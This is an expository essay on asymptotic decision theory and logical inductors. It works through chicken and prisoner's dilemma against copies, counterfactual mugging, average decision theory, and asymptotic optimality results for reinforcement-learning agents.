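$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}R^F_t>0.$$

Since a regret-free embedder's argmax agent already keeps up with the candidates, ADT would keep up with them too.

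The attempted proof looks for a trader who can exploit any failure. Let *G* be the true embedder, and let *F* be a false one that also passes the filter and infinitely often has the highest score by a clear margin. On each round where *F* has that lead, the trader buys shares in $G(\mathrm{am}^F)$ and $F(\mathrm{ADT})$ and sells shares in $F(\mathrm{am}^F)$ and $G(\mathrm{ADT})$. A share in a quantity pays that quantity's value.

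For example, suppose the inductor expects 0.9 from $F(\mathrm{am}^F)$ and 0.6 from $G(\mathrm{am}^G)$. Because *G* is regret-free, $G(\mathrm{am}^F)$ can cost at most about 0.6. The two shares involving ADT have nearly the same price, because both embedders pass the filter, so buying one and selling the other costs almost nothing. The trader thus receives at least 0.3 at the outset. ADT then uses *F*, which means that it does exactly what $\mathrm{am}^F$ does. The two purchases are now worth the same as the two sales, and the trader keeps the 0.3. A logical inductor can't allow this to happen infinitely often. (The deductive process must also reveal promptly which agent ADT copied, since the inductor values a trader's holdings at their worst possible outcome.)

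The trade requires knowing in advance that ADT will use *F*. If several embedders have almost the same score, the trader can't know this, and a bet on the wrong one may lose money. An obvious solution is to make each set of trades conditional on ADT using the relevant embedder, so that all but one are void. But the trader then sells $F(\mathrm{am}^F)$ at its conditional price,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)\mid \mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^F_t\bigr),$$

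which can be lower than the unconditional 0.9. Even a regret-free embedder may give its argmax agent less on the occasions when ADT copies it. Appel tried more elaborate trades, and they all failed at this point.

### The October 2018 theorem

Appel's follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, reports that the game of chicken refutes Conjecture 1 as stated. The paper's second filter requires the missing equality to hold, at least approximately, for any embedder that ADT uses with more than negligible probability. With both filters, ADT keeps up with the argmax agent of the true embedder even if the embedders aren't regret-free.

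The proof supposes, for contradiction, that ADT's expected payoff keeps falling short of the true embedder's expected payoff for its argmax agent by some fixed amount. ADT's expected payoff is an average over the embedders it might use, weighted by their probabilities. If an embedder clearly fails a filter, the true embedder beats it, so a trader can profit by betting that ADT won't use it, and the inductor can't keep giving it a noticeable probability. For each remaining embedder, ADT's expected payoff from using it is close to that embedder's own expected payoff for its argmax agent. ADT picks the embedder for which this last value is highest, and the true embedder is one of the options, so the shortfall can't persist.

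To get from expected payoffs to actual ones, the theorem assumes that the inductor's errors about the real payoff average out to zero, and that its errors about the argmax agent's payoff do too. The first assumption is more plausible, because the real payoff arrives by the next round. Appel shows that it would hold automatically if traders were told how much they could lose in the worst case. The second can fail in a "perverse" environment where information about the argmax agent's payoff is too sparse.

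The theorem also needs a fixed, finite list of embedders. Appel would like the list to grow until it contains any sufficiently well-behaved computable environment, but the small errors that the filters allow then add up. With *n* embedders, the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/*n* for the total error to go to zero. If the agent adds an embedder every round, the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/*t*, and the true embedder may then fail the filters. The profit from betting against a bad embedder also shrinks as the list grows, perhaps so quickly that traders have too little incentive to correct its price.

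### What the new filters buy

The evil problem is a simple test of the new filters, though the following calculation is not Appel's. Suppose the predictor targets ADT, and the list contains the regret-free *G* and an embedder *H* in which the prediction is about ADT whatever action is inserted. Inserting ADT gives the real payoff in both, so both pass the original filter. If ADT is more than 50.5 percent likely to take the shiny box, *H* gives over $505 for the blank box, so ADT takes the blank box. If it is less likely, the shiny box does better in both embedders. ADT therefore ends up earning $5.05 a round, though always taking the shiny box would earn it $10.

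The new filters remove most of this loss. *H* assigns a large payoff to the blank box, but the box is empty when ADT takes it. Once the tolerance is small, *H* passes the filters only if ADT rarely uses it. ADT therefore takes the shiny box on almost every round, and its average payoff approaches $10. If *H* were the only embedder on the list, ADT would be identical to its argmax agent. It would then have no regret by the theorem's measure but earn only $5.05.

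The commenter on the follow-up questioned whether the filters achieve anything new, knowing of no example in which the amended ADT does better than the older agents, which rate each action by its conditional expected payoff. An embedder that uses those conditional expectations always passes both filters. If they are 0.6 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, any other embedder that recommends *a* must give it about 0.6 to pass, and one that recommends *b* must give it about 0.3. None can offer more than 0.6, so ADT's optimistic choice gains nothing from including them. The Newcomb calculation supports the objection, since the combined filter made ADT two-box there, as the older agents do.

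The argument is weaker for embedders that ADT rarely uses, because the filters hardly constrain them. In the five-and-ten problem, the rich trader keeps the conditional estimate for the $10 low. An embedder that gives the correct value of $10 passes the filters while ADT is unlikely to use it, and its higher score then leads ADT to try it. The trader loses money on every trial. If the tolerance shrinks slowly enough for the trials to continue, the estimate rises to $10 and ADT can take the $10 from then on, without the permanent losses of a fixed exploration rate.

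## Chicken against a copy of oneself

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. In Appel's version, a player who goes straight earns 1 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash, while a player who swerves earns 0.8 whatever the other does. Going straight is therefore better only if the opponent is more than 80 percent likely to swerve. If both players run the same ADT program, anything that leads one to go straight also leads the other to do so.

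Appel found a mistake in the argument that had led researchers to set ADT aside, but an ADT agent can still crash into its copy in about one round in ten.

### The argument that both copies always go straight

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers three embedders for this game. The *copy* embedder *G* puts the inserted agent in both players' places. In the *spoofer* embedder *F*, the inserted agent plays against an ADT agent that correctly believes it is facing the inserted agent. In the *delusion* embedder *H*, the opponent is an ADT agent that believes it is facing ADT, whichever agent is inserted. The name "delusion" comes from someone else, and the essay states a preference for calling *H* the "real" embedder. It also says that whether *F* or *H* represents the situation better is very debatable.

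According to the essay, inserting ADT into any of the three recreates the real game, so they all pass the reality filter. ADT then chooses the most favourable, *F*. An opponent that knows the agent always goes straight can get 0.8 by swerving and nothing otherwise, so it learns to swerve. *F* therefore gives "always straight" a payoff of 1, the highest possible. ADT copies that candidate, the other player does the same, and they crash.

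The essay sums this up as each copy thinking it moves first. If one driver really could commit to going straight before the other decided, that driver would earn 1.

### One name for two programs

Appel replies in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* that *F* would not keep passing the filter. Suppose that ADT, with all three embedders on its list, settled on going straight. Its real payoff would be 0. But the opponent in *F* has only one embedder on its list, the one in which it faces the inserted agent, so it would learn to swerve. ADT's payoff in *F* would then be 1, and *F* would fail the filter. Swerving would be the better choice under both of the other embedders, which contradicts the assumption that ADT settled on going straight.

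Appel thinks the original argument went wrong by using the name "ADT" both for an agent with one embedder and for an agent with three. These are different programs, so inserting ADT into *F* does not recreate the real game.

This refutes the claim that ADT always goes straight. Appel also concludes that ADT converges to swerving, but that doesn't follow, because *H* recommends swerving only while ADT seems likely to go straight and switches to going straight once ADT seems likely to swerve.

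Even *F* may not disappear completely. If the list contains only *F* and *G*, *F* keeps coming back, as the false embedder did in the earlier example with two actions. *F* passes whenever ADT is unlikely enough to go straight, and ADT then goes straight and crashes. This happens less and less often as the tolerance shrinks.

### An opponent that recognises its copy

One of ADT's inventors first welcomed the rebuttal in the comments, saying that researchers hadn't been checking decision theory arguments rigorously enough. After checking further, they became suspicious of the rebuttal. Since the limiting 2016 agent may not be computable, they considered two agents with the same fixed ε and embedders with this ε written into them.

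In the inventor's embedder, the opponent is an ADT agent that knows which agent it is facing. If it faces NeverSwerveBot, a program that always goes straight, it swerves and NeverSwerveBot gets 1. If it faces ADT, the game is the same as the real one. ADT's payoff in the embedder is therefore provably equal to its real payoff, and the filter can't reject the embedder, even if both payoffs are 0. So ADT keeps expecting 1 from copying NeverSwerveBot and crashes every time.

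Appel replied that the inductor would learn that ADT always goes straight, and would then assign ADT the same expected payoff as NeverSwerveBot. The inventor answered that this treats embedders as functions of actions rather than of agents. Two programs can provably make the same moves and still get different payoffs from an opponent that can tell them apart.

The embedder may be right about NeverSwerveBot, since the opponent might well swerve if that program replaced ADT. ADT goes wrong because it expects the opponent to swerve also when ADT itself makes the same moves as NeverSwerveBot.

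Appel then asked whether the 2016 continuity condition would exclude this embedder. It would, because an ADT agent that always goes straight behaves exactly like NeverSwerveBot, but the two payoffs differ by 1. The inventor agreed and concluded that the answer "might depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders".

Leaving this embedder off the list doesn't make ADT worse at predicting its own payoff, since *G* gives the right payoff for ADT too. Appel's 2018 version excludes it automatically, because an embedder there receives only an action, not the program that chose it. But neither restriction changes the opponent, and if the real opponent recognises programs, the real game is discontinuous. The inventor added that this is why the 2016 optimality proof can't apply to chicken.

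However, continuity does not exclude *G* or *H*. In both, a small change in an inserted agent's probability of swerving causes only a small change in its expected payoff. Appel's attempt to disprove Conjecture 1, described in the same write-up, needs only these two embedders.

### How ADT comes to earn 0.729

Under Conjecture 1, ADT should do at least as well as the argmax agents of regret-free embedders that pass the filter. Appel tests this with three candidates: "always straight", "always swerve", and one that uses a random-number generator to swerve 90 percent of the time.

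In *G*, both players take the inserted action, but they draw their random numbers separately. If each swerves with probability *s*, the expected payoff is

$$0.8s+(1-s)s=1.8s-s^2.$$

The first term is the payoff from swerving, and the second is the payoff from going straight while the other player swerves. The sum is highest when 1.8 − 2*s* = 0, which gives *s* = 0.9 and a payoff of 1.62 − 0.81 = 0.81. Always swerving would give 0.8 and always going straight would give 0, so the argmax agent of *G* consults the generator.

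In *H*, the inserted action affects only one player, and the other player is ADT. Let *q* be the probability that ADT uses *G* on this round. If it uses *G*, it swerves with probability 0.9, and if it uses *H* to go straight, it doesn't swerve. The opponent therefore swerves with probability 0.9*q*, which is also the expected payoff for going straight in *H*.

ADT can't settle on *G*. If it predictably used *G*, then *q* would be close to 1, and *H* would give 0.9 for going straight. This is more than the 0.81 available in *G*, so ADT would switch to *H*.

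ADT cannot settle on *H* either. If it predictably used *H*, it would go straight whenever it seemed more than 80 percent likely to swerve, and swerve whenever it seemed less likely than that. Its probability of swerving would settle at 0.8, where every candidate has an expected payoff of 0.8 in *H*. (The write-up gives 0.8 as the probability of going straight, which must be a mistake.) The expected payoff in *G* would be 0.81, so ADT would switch back to *G*.

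Appel gives 0.8 as the expected payoff of *H*'s argmax agent in this case, but it is lower because the opponent runs the same program and goes straight whenever the agent does. If the agent chose only between the two constant candidates, it would crash in one round in five and earn 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The contradiction still holds, but the earlier essay's claim that an agent using only *H* would not crash into itself is wrong for the 2018 agent.

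The remaining possibility is that the inductor can't predict which embedder ADT will use. The two best payoffs must then be nearly equal, because a clear difference would make the choice predictable. Setting 0.9*q* = 0.81 gives *q* = 0.9. If *q* were higher, *H* would look better and ADT would use *G* less. A lower *q* would have the opposite effect.

| Candidate | Expected payoff in *G* | Expected payoff in *H* when *q* = 0.9 |
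|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Swerve with probability 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.801 |

Adding generators with other probabilities would change nothing. In *G*, 0.9 is already the best probability. In *H*, a mixture of swerving and going straight can't beat the better of the two.

On 90 percent of rounds, both copies use *G* and earn 0.81 on average. On the other 10 percent, both use *H*, go straight and crash. ADT's expected payoff is therefore

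$$0.9\times 0.81+0.1\times 0=0.729.$$

This is 0.081 less than the value each embedder assigns to its own argmax agent, and 0.071 less than the 0.8 that "always swerve" would get against any opponent.

The loss arises because the copies always choose the same embedder. If they chose independently, an agent using *H* would face an opponent that swerved 81 percent of the time, and each copy would average about 0.802. *H* gives the right payoff for going straight if ADT chooses its embedder on this round independently of its opponent, but exact copies never choose independently. The filter can't detect this dependence, because inserting ADT itself into either embedder gives 0.729, the actual payoff.

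Appel was "moderately sure" that this is the only stable state but had no proof. The disproof also requires both embedders to be regret-free. *G* clearly is, since no action in it gives more than 0.81. As of September 2018, there was still no proof that *H* is regret-free, though Appel suspected that it is and that the conjecture is therefore false.

A proof that *H* is regret-free would have to show that optimizing for some other embedder can't produce an agent that goes straight when ADT uses *G* and swerves when ADT uses *H*. Such an agent would earn 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 in *H*, more than the argmax agent's 0.81. It seems unlikely that optimization could produce one, because no efficient trader can predict ADT's choice. But every argmax agent uses the same inductor as ADT, so the small price movements that decide ADT's choice might also affect another agent's.

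A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* called chicken a counterexample to the conjecture without this qualification. It describes the same balance between *G* and *H* but doesn't prove that *H* is regret-free. Whether ADT falls short of "always swerve" depends only on whether it reaches the state Appel describes, not on whether *H* is regret-free.

### Filtering out the delusion

The amended reality filter makes a separate comparison with reality for each embedder that ADT might use. Appel said that it blocks some environments in which the conjecture fails, but not chicken. Given that ADT uses *G*, the expected payoff for inserting ADT is 0.81 in *G*, in *H* and in reality. Given that ADT uses *H*, the expected payoff is 0 in all three. Both embedders match reality exactly in each case, so they pass however strict the tolerance is.

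So under both embedders, ADT crashes whenever it uses *H*. ADT uses *H* anyway because it ranks *H* by the payoff for inserting "always straight", which is 0.81. The amended filter never compares this payoff with the 0 that ADT gets when it acts on *H*.

The second filter, which Appel added in October, does make this comparison. For *H*, the difference is 0.81, or 0.081 when weighted by the 10 percent chance that ADT uses *H*. So *H* fails once the tolerance is below 0.081, while *G* passes because both of its figures are 0.81. As the tolerance shrinks, ADT uses *H* less and less often and its average payoff approaches 0.81, provided *G* keeps passing.

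Similar filtering led ADT to two-box in the repeated Newcomb's problem, where the prediction did not depend on the action taken that round. The outcome is better here because whenever ADT goes straight because of *H*, its copy does too, and the conditional payoff reflects this.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Demski complained in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* that ADT doesn't learn the counterfactuals he would want in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. He mentioned this in passing, as a reason to doubt ADT's optimistic way of learning, and didn't work out the example. He was writing about the 2016 version, but the 2018 agent with its original filter has the same problem.

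Suppose that each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing. *G*, which puts the agent's action in both places, gives 0.7 for cooperating and 0.3 for defecting. *H*, in which the opponent is ADT whatever the agent does, gives more for defecting. If ADT cooperates with probability *c*, the expected payoff for defecting in *H* is

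$$c+0.3(1-c)=0.3+0.7c.$$

This exceeds 0.7 when *c* is above 4/7. ADT then uses *H* and defects, and when *c* is lower it uses *G* and cooperates. It ends up cooperating on about 57 percent of rounds. Its copy makes the same move on every round, so each gets an average payoff of about 0.53, although both could have had 0.7.

The second filter helps here too. When ADT defects, so does its copy, and the real payoff is 0.3 rather than the larger amount that *H* gives. *H* can pass only if ADT rarely uses it, so the rate of cooperation approaches 100 percent. This requires *G* to be on the list, because with *H* alone, ADT defects every time and earns 0.3.

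### When the players are not copies

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, listed in MIRI's *June 2018 Newsletter*, studies the older agents, which explore and rate each action by its conditional expected payoff. Under some assumptions, the long-run pattern of play between these agents is a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that a player who knows only its own move and the overall pattern can't expect to gain by making a different move.

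In chicken, a traffic light can produce a correlated equilibrium. In each round, one driver sees green and goes straight, while the other sees red and swerves. The driver with the green light gets 1 and would get only 0.8 by swerving. The driver with the red light gets 0.8 and would crash by going straight. If each driver has the green light half the time, each averages 0.9.

The proof adapts a 1997 result about players whose forecasts are well calibrated. Apart from exploration, a player goes straight only when its inductor assigns at least 80 percent probability to the opponent swerving. Since the inductor is calibrated, the opponent swerves on at least 80 percent of those rounds in the long run, so going straight is a best response to the opponent's average behaviour on them. The same argument works for any action and any finite game, because an action that is a best response to each of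 several forecasts is also a best response to their average.

The argument assumes "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit, a player's probabilities for the opponent's move do not change when it conditions on its own move. A much stronger opponent can violate this assumption. In the write-up's example, a player tries to choose a different side of a coin from the opponent, but also gets a small prize if both choose heads. The opponent can foresee all the player's moves except exploration, so the player learns to choose heads and take the small prize. This is not an equilibrium, because the player would do better choosing tails against an opponent who always chooses heads.

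Exact copies violate the assumption too. In Appel's stable state, ADT goes straight on 19 percent of rounds, and its copy swerves on about 43 percent of those, far below the 80 percent that would justify going straight. When ADT swerves, its copy also swerves 90 percent of the time, so going straight would have been better on those rounds. ADT's play is therefore not a correlated equilibrium. Even the best result in *G*, where both copies swerve 90 percent of the time and earn 0.81, is not an equilibrium, because a player who could change its move independently would go straight and earn 0.9.

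A commenter asked whether the author could prove the assumption in any non-trivial case, such as when the players are perfectly symmetric. Symmetric players might satisfy it if they explored independently, but not if each could tell that the other would make the same choice in every round.

The write-up also sketches, without proof, how two different inductors could reach the traffic-light outcome by accident. In the sketch, a rich trader in one player's market pushes down the estimate for swerving on even-numbered days, and a rich trader in the other's does the same on odd-numbered days. Each player then goes straight on the days its trader targets, and the other learns to swerve on those days. The pattern can continue after the traders run out of money, because a player that explores going straight on the wrong day crashes. With Appel's payoffs, both players would average about 0.9. Two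 exact copies couldn't take turns, because the rich trader would make them go straight on the same days.

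## Counterfactual mugging, and average payoff in place of a constant one

In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, ADT misjudges how its opponent's action depends on its own, but in *counterfactual mugging* it can have a correct model of the environment and still earn far less than one of its own candidates. A predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On one outcome, Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. On the other, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid if asked.

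In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski considers a series of such encounters that uses consecutive digits of π as coins. Suppose Omega asks for the $100 when the digit is even and hands out the $10,000 when it is odd. If half the digits are odd in the long run, an agent that always pays earns on average

$$\tfrac12\times 10{,}000-\tfrac12\times 100=4{,}950$$

dollars a round, while an agent that always refuses earns nothing. (Nobody has proved that half the digits of π are odd, but the digits computed so far fit this.)

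### Why ADT refuses

By the time ADT estimates its payoff for the current round, the inductor's predictions already reflect the digit. If the digit is even, paying yields −$100 and refusing yields nothing, so ADT refuses. If it is odd, the inductor's estimate for "always pay" is $10,000, and ADT may well copy that candidate. Copying it doesn't earn the reward, because the reward depends on what ADT would have done with an even digit. ADT therefore earns nothing on either kind of round, and "always pay" keeps an average lead of $4,950.

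Garrabrant describes a similar problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, with a random bit in place of the digit. The agent knows the bit, but a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0. But when the bit is 1, the agent can no longer influence what it would have done had the bit been 0, and when the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, so it learns to take the $10 every time. A stronger predictor doesn't help here, although it would have in the repeated Newcomb's problem.

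Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. People who want to be able to keep a secret should behave the same way whether or not they have one, even if this hurts them socially, and the same reasoning applies to much of poker. He also points out that before the agent learns the bit, it would want to commit to taking the $5 if the bit is 0. It would therefore prefer to run a different decision theory, which he considers a bad sign for any theory.

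*Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed *updateless decision theory* for problems like this, and counterfactual mugging is its first example. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* explains that an agent using such a theory chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, without first updating on what it has observed. It therefore pays Omega. With an ordinary coin, the agent can evaluate policies using its prior, the probabilities it had before seeing the coin. Garrabrant objects that a logical inductor has no comparable prior. Its early prices are not a Bayesian distribution that it conditions to get later prices.

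### A constant action with a changing payoff

The 2016 dominance theorem doesn't apply here because it requires convergent agents to have convergent expected payoffs. "Always pay" does the same thing every round, so it is convergent, but its expected payoff keeps switching between −$100 and $10,000 once the inductor can predict the digits.

ADT would pay if the agent had to commit before the inductor could tell odd digits from even ones. The expected payoff of "always pay" would then settle near $4,950 on every round, so the problem would meet the requirement.

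Alternating bits violate the same requirement, but there ADT benefits from choosing afresh each round because each guess affects only its own round. In counterfactual mugging, paying on even rounds brings a benefit on odd rounds, so an agent that ranks its options by the current round's payoff cannot weigh the payment against the benefit.

### Average decision theory

Demski's alternative, *average decision theory*, published in May 2017, ranks strategies by their average payoff over all rounds so far. Let $U_i$ be the payoff on round *i* and

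$$\bar U_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i.$$

For any strategy *B*, let $\bar U^B_n$ be the value this average would have had if the agent had acted like *B* throughout. The agent has a finite list of strategies and an accuracy margin ε > 0. On round *n*, it works out which strategy it used on round *n* − 1 and computes $\bar U^B_{n-1}$ for every strategy on the list. If another strategy's average exceeds the current one's by more than ε, the agent switches to that strategy. Otherwise it keeps the current one. The averages stop at round *n* − 1 because the payoff on round *n* usually depends on the action the agent is still computing.

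The first ten decimal digits of π are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Suppose ε is $500 and the agent starts with "always refuse". The first digit is odd, so "always pay" would have earned $10,000. The agent switches to it and loses $100 on the second digit, which is even. After ten rounds, with seven odd digits and three even ones, the average for "always pay" is $6,970. The agent has no reason to switch back, and it keeps paying even though it can calculate every digit.

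In the comments, another researcher suggested that averaging introduces artificial uncertainty about mathematical facts. Demski accepted this but described the uncertainty as pretending not to know *which* problem in the sequence the agent is facing. The agent uses the latest estimates for all the rounds together, so it doesn't have to forget a particular fact or go back to an earlier stage of the inductor.

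The theory assumes that the agent can find out what another strategy would have earned. Demski assumes a trustworthy formal theory of such counterfactuals, and admits that this solves the five-and-ten problem "by decree". In ADT, the agent at least tries to learn them by filtering embedders. If the averages are too hard to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates, which have the same limits as the averages.

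### What the theorem requires

The first of the two conditions in Demski's theorem is that $\bar U^B_n$ approaches a limit for every strategy *B* on the list. This is much weaker than requiring the payoffs themselves to converge, and counterfactual mugging satisfies it if the proportion of odd digits converges.

The second is *tail-dependence*. Take any two strategies *B* and *C* that act identically from some round onwards. If the average for *B* has a limit, then the average for *C* must have the same limit:

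$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\bar U^B_n=\lim_{n\to\infty}\bar U^C_n.$$

Payoffs may depend on earlier actions, but following a good strategy for long enough must make up for any initial mistakes. When both conditions hold, the agent's average payoff has a limit that is at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list.

The proof resembles the argument for the version of SADT that switches only when another candidate leads by more than η. Once every average is within ε/2 of its limit, each switch takes the agent to a strategy with a higher limit, so the switching eventually stops if the list is finite. From then on, the agent acts exactly like some strategy *B*, so by tail-dependence it gets the same average as *B*. No other limit can exceed *B*'s by more than ε, because the agent would then switch again.

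In Demski's version of the argument, the agent never switches again once the averages vary by less than ε/2. This is slightly too strong. Suppose ε is 0.1, the current strategy averages 0.50 and a rival averages 0.59. If they drift to 0.49 and 0.60, the agent still switches. The argument above allows for such a switch, and its conclusion is the same.

Ranking strategies by their averages can also lower the payoff. On the alternating bits, SADT can earn nearly 1 by switching between "always guess 1" and "always guess 0", but Demski's agent sticks with one of them and earns 0.5. It can do better only if its list includes a strategy that itself alternates, which the theorem allows.

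### Early actions and small differences

Tail-dependence limits the effect of early actions, while the continuity condition in the 2016 theorem limits the effect of small differences in behaviour. As Appel recalled it, the condition compares how two agents behave on the same round. If they eventually act alike, their expected payoffs must eventually be close, whatever they did before. A continuous embedder is therefore also tail-dependent when judged by expected payoffs.

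A tail-dependent problem need not be continuous. Newcomb's problem with a threshold predictor isn't continuous, but it is tail-dependent if the predictor knows the agent's exact probability of one-boxing on each round. In that case, two strategies with the same probabilities from round 100 onwards get the same payoffs from that round on.

Demski can use the weaker condition because his agent eventually does exactly what some strategy on its list does. SADT only approaches a mixture of candidates, so its theorem needs an assumption about what happens to agents that behave almost alike. In the matching game, where the even mixture earns 0.5, Demski's agent stays with one of the two constant strategies and earns 1.

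### The choice of sequence

Average decision theory applies to a problem only as part of an infinite sequence, and its answer can depend on the sequence chosen. Suppose the sequence contains only the rounds on which the digit of π is even. "Always pay" loses $100 on every round and "always refuse" loses nothing, so the agent refuses. Yet an agent facing all the digits is in the same position whenever the digit is even and Omega asks for $100.

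Changing the mixture of rounds has to go quite far before it changes the answer. If a proportion *q* of the digits are odd, "always pay" averages

$$10{,}000q-100(1-q),$$

which is positive as long as *q* is more than 1/101. The agent thus pays if odd digits make up 2 percent of its sequence (provided ε is small enough) and refuses if they make up half a percent.

Demski compares the sequence to the prior in updateless decision theory, since both determine which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests choosing the broader sequence by default, but doubts that anyone will find a good notion of a universal sequence. He also considers requiring good performance on many sequences at once. This might work if none of them is part of another. But the even digits are part of the sequence of all digits, so the two sequences could require different actions on the same round, and an agent cannot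 both pay and refuse.

### A trap with two actions

Demski also notes that even if a single early decision matters forever, his agent ignores this when it chooses. The following example, which is not his, shows how much damage this can do.

Action *a* yields 0.5 on every round until the agent first takes action *b*. The first *b* yields 0.9 but triggers a trap, after which *a* yields 0 and *b* yields 0.3 forever. The strategies are "always *a*", whose average payoff is 0.5, and "always *b*", whose average payoff starts at 0.9 and falls towards 0.3. Suppose the agent starts with *a* and ε is 0.1.

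| Round | Average for "always *a*" before the round | Average for "always *b*" before the round | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | *a* | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | *b* | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | *b* | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | *b* | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.386 | *a* | 0 |

The agent falls into the trap on round 2. On round 8 it correctly calculates that "always *a*" would have been better and switches to it permanently, but *a* now yields 0 while *b* still yields 0.3. The agent compares two strategies it could have followed from the beginning, which doesn't determine what it should do after taking *b* once.

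The environment violates tail-dependence because the policies "always *a*" and "*b* once, then always *a*" act identically from the second round but have different average payoffs, 0.5 and zero respectively.

An ADT agent with an embedder that tracks its actual history would do better in the trap, but it would still enter it. On round 1 it takes *b* for the 0.9, because it counts only the current payoff. After that the embedder gives 0 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, so it keeps taking *b*. By the definition of dominance, ADT has no shortfall against "always *a*", because the embedder inserts *a* into a world where the trap has already closed, which leaves out the 0.2 a round that ADT lost by entering it.

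### Optimal from here on

Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, uses a similar standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define optimality for agents that know nothing about their environment except that some program computes it. Their agents also care about future rounds. If $\gamma_k$ is the weight that an agent gives to the reward $r_k$ on round *k*, the value of policy π in environment μ, after the history *h* of everything before round *t*, is

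$$V^\pi_\mu(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h\Bigr],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value in the same range. Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if $V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$ goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over all rounds goes to zero, so the agent can still make infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

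Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the weights on successive rounds are computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. For example, suppose each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so that the next three rounds carry about 27 percent of the total weight. "Up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" three times in a row, because each time its value would drop to 0.36 or less. A second environment is identical until the agent has stopped, but after that, three consecutive "downs" make every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so it gets at most 0.5, while an agent that took "down" from then on would have a value of about 0.73.

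No deterministic computable policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run the policy and give a payoff of 1 for any action the policy doesn't choose, much as the predictor in Appel's problem with the shiny box puts the money where the agent won't look. An incomputable policy can be weakly optimal if the weights shrink geometrically, as in the example above. It explores in bursts that become longer but rarer. But for weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), no policy is even weakly optimal. An agent with these weights looks further ahead as time passes, so exploration that starts on round *t* may have to last another *t* rounds, and repeating this forever loses too much payoff on average.

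### What randomness makes possible

An agent that randomizes can keep exploring forever while its chance of exploring goes to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/*t* on round *t*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter use this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) to avoid the 2011 impossibility result. Their agent, Inq, is strongly optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, as long as the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted.

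Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. It considers expeditions of every length but decides again each round whether to continue one. If it committed to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply every time one began. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and exploration eventually becomes rare.

*Thompson sampling* is a simpler method. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected difference between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. The chance that the agent does noticeably badly on round *t* therefore also goes to zero, though the proof gives no rate.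 This is weaker than strong optimality, because a single run may still contain infinitely many bad rounds.

These guarantees only concern what the agent can achieve from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that deliberately enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. In the example with the trap, an agent that takes *b* forever gets 0.3 a round and is asymptotically optimal. Demski's agent does not meet even this standard.

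*Regret* is a stricter measure, which compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no agent can make its average regret vanish in all general environments, because it may get stuck in a trap. Leike and colleagues prove that average regret vanishes for Thompson sampling, but they also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Demski's theorem also compares the agent with strategies followed from the first round, and tail-dependence serves the same purpose there as that assumption.

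### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality may harm an agent in a dangerous environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for any given event, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They call an advanced agent that can't destroy itself "incapacitated" because it has lost a great deal of ordinary ability. A person with a pen, for example, can seriously harm themselves.

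The theorem assumes that the agent can't obtain nearly maximal rewards forever. The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action that a program can describe, for as long as opportunities recur. Suppose it has tried one 50 times, always with poor results. Those results are consistent with a computable environment in which the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent had infinitely many opportunities for a 51st attempt and never made one, it would fall short of optimal in that environment forever. The same argument applies after any number of attempts.

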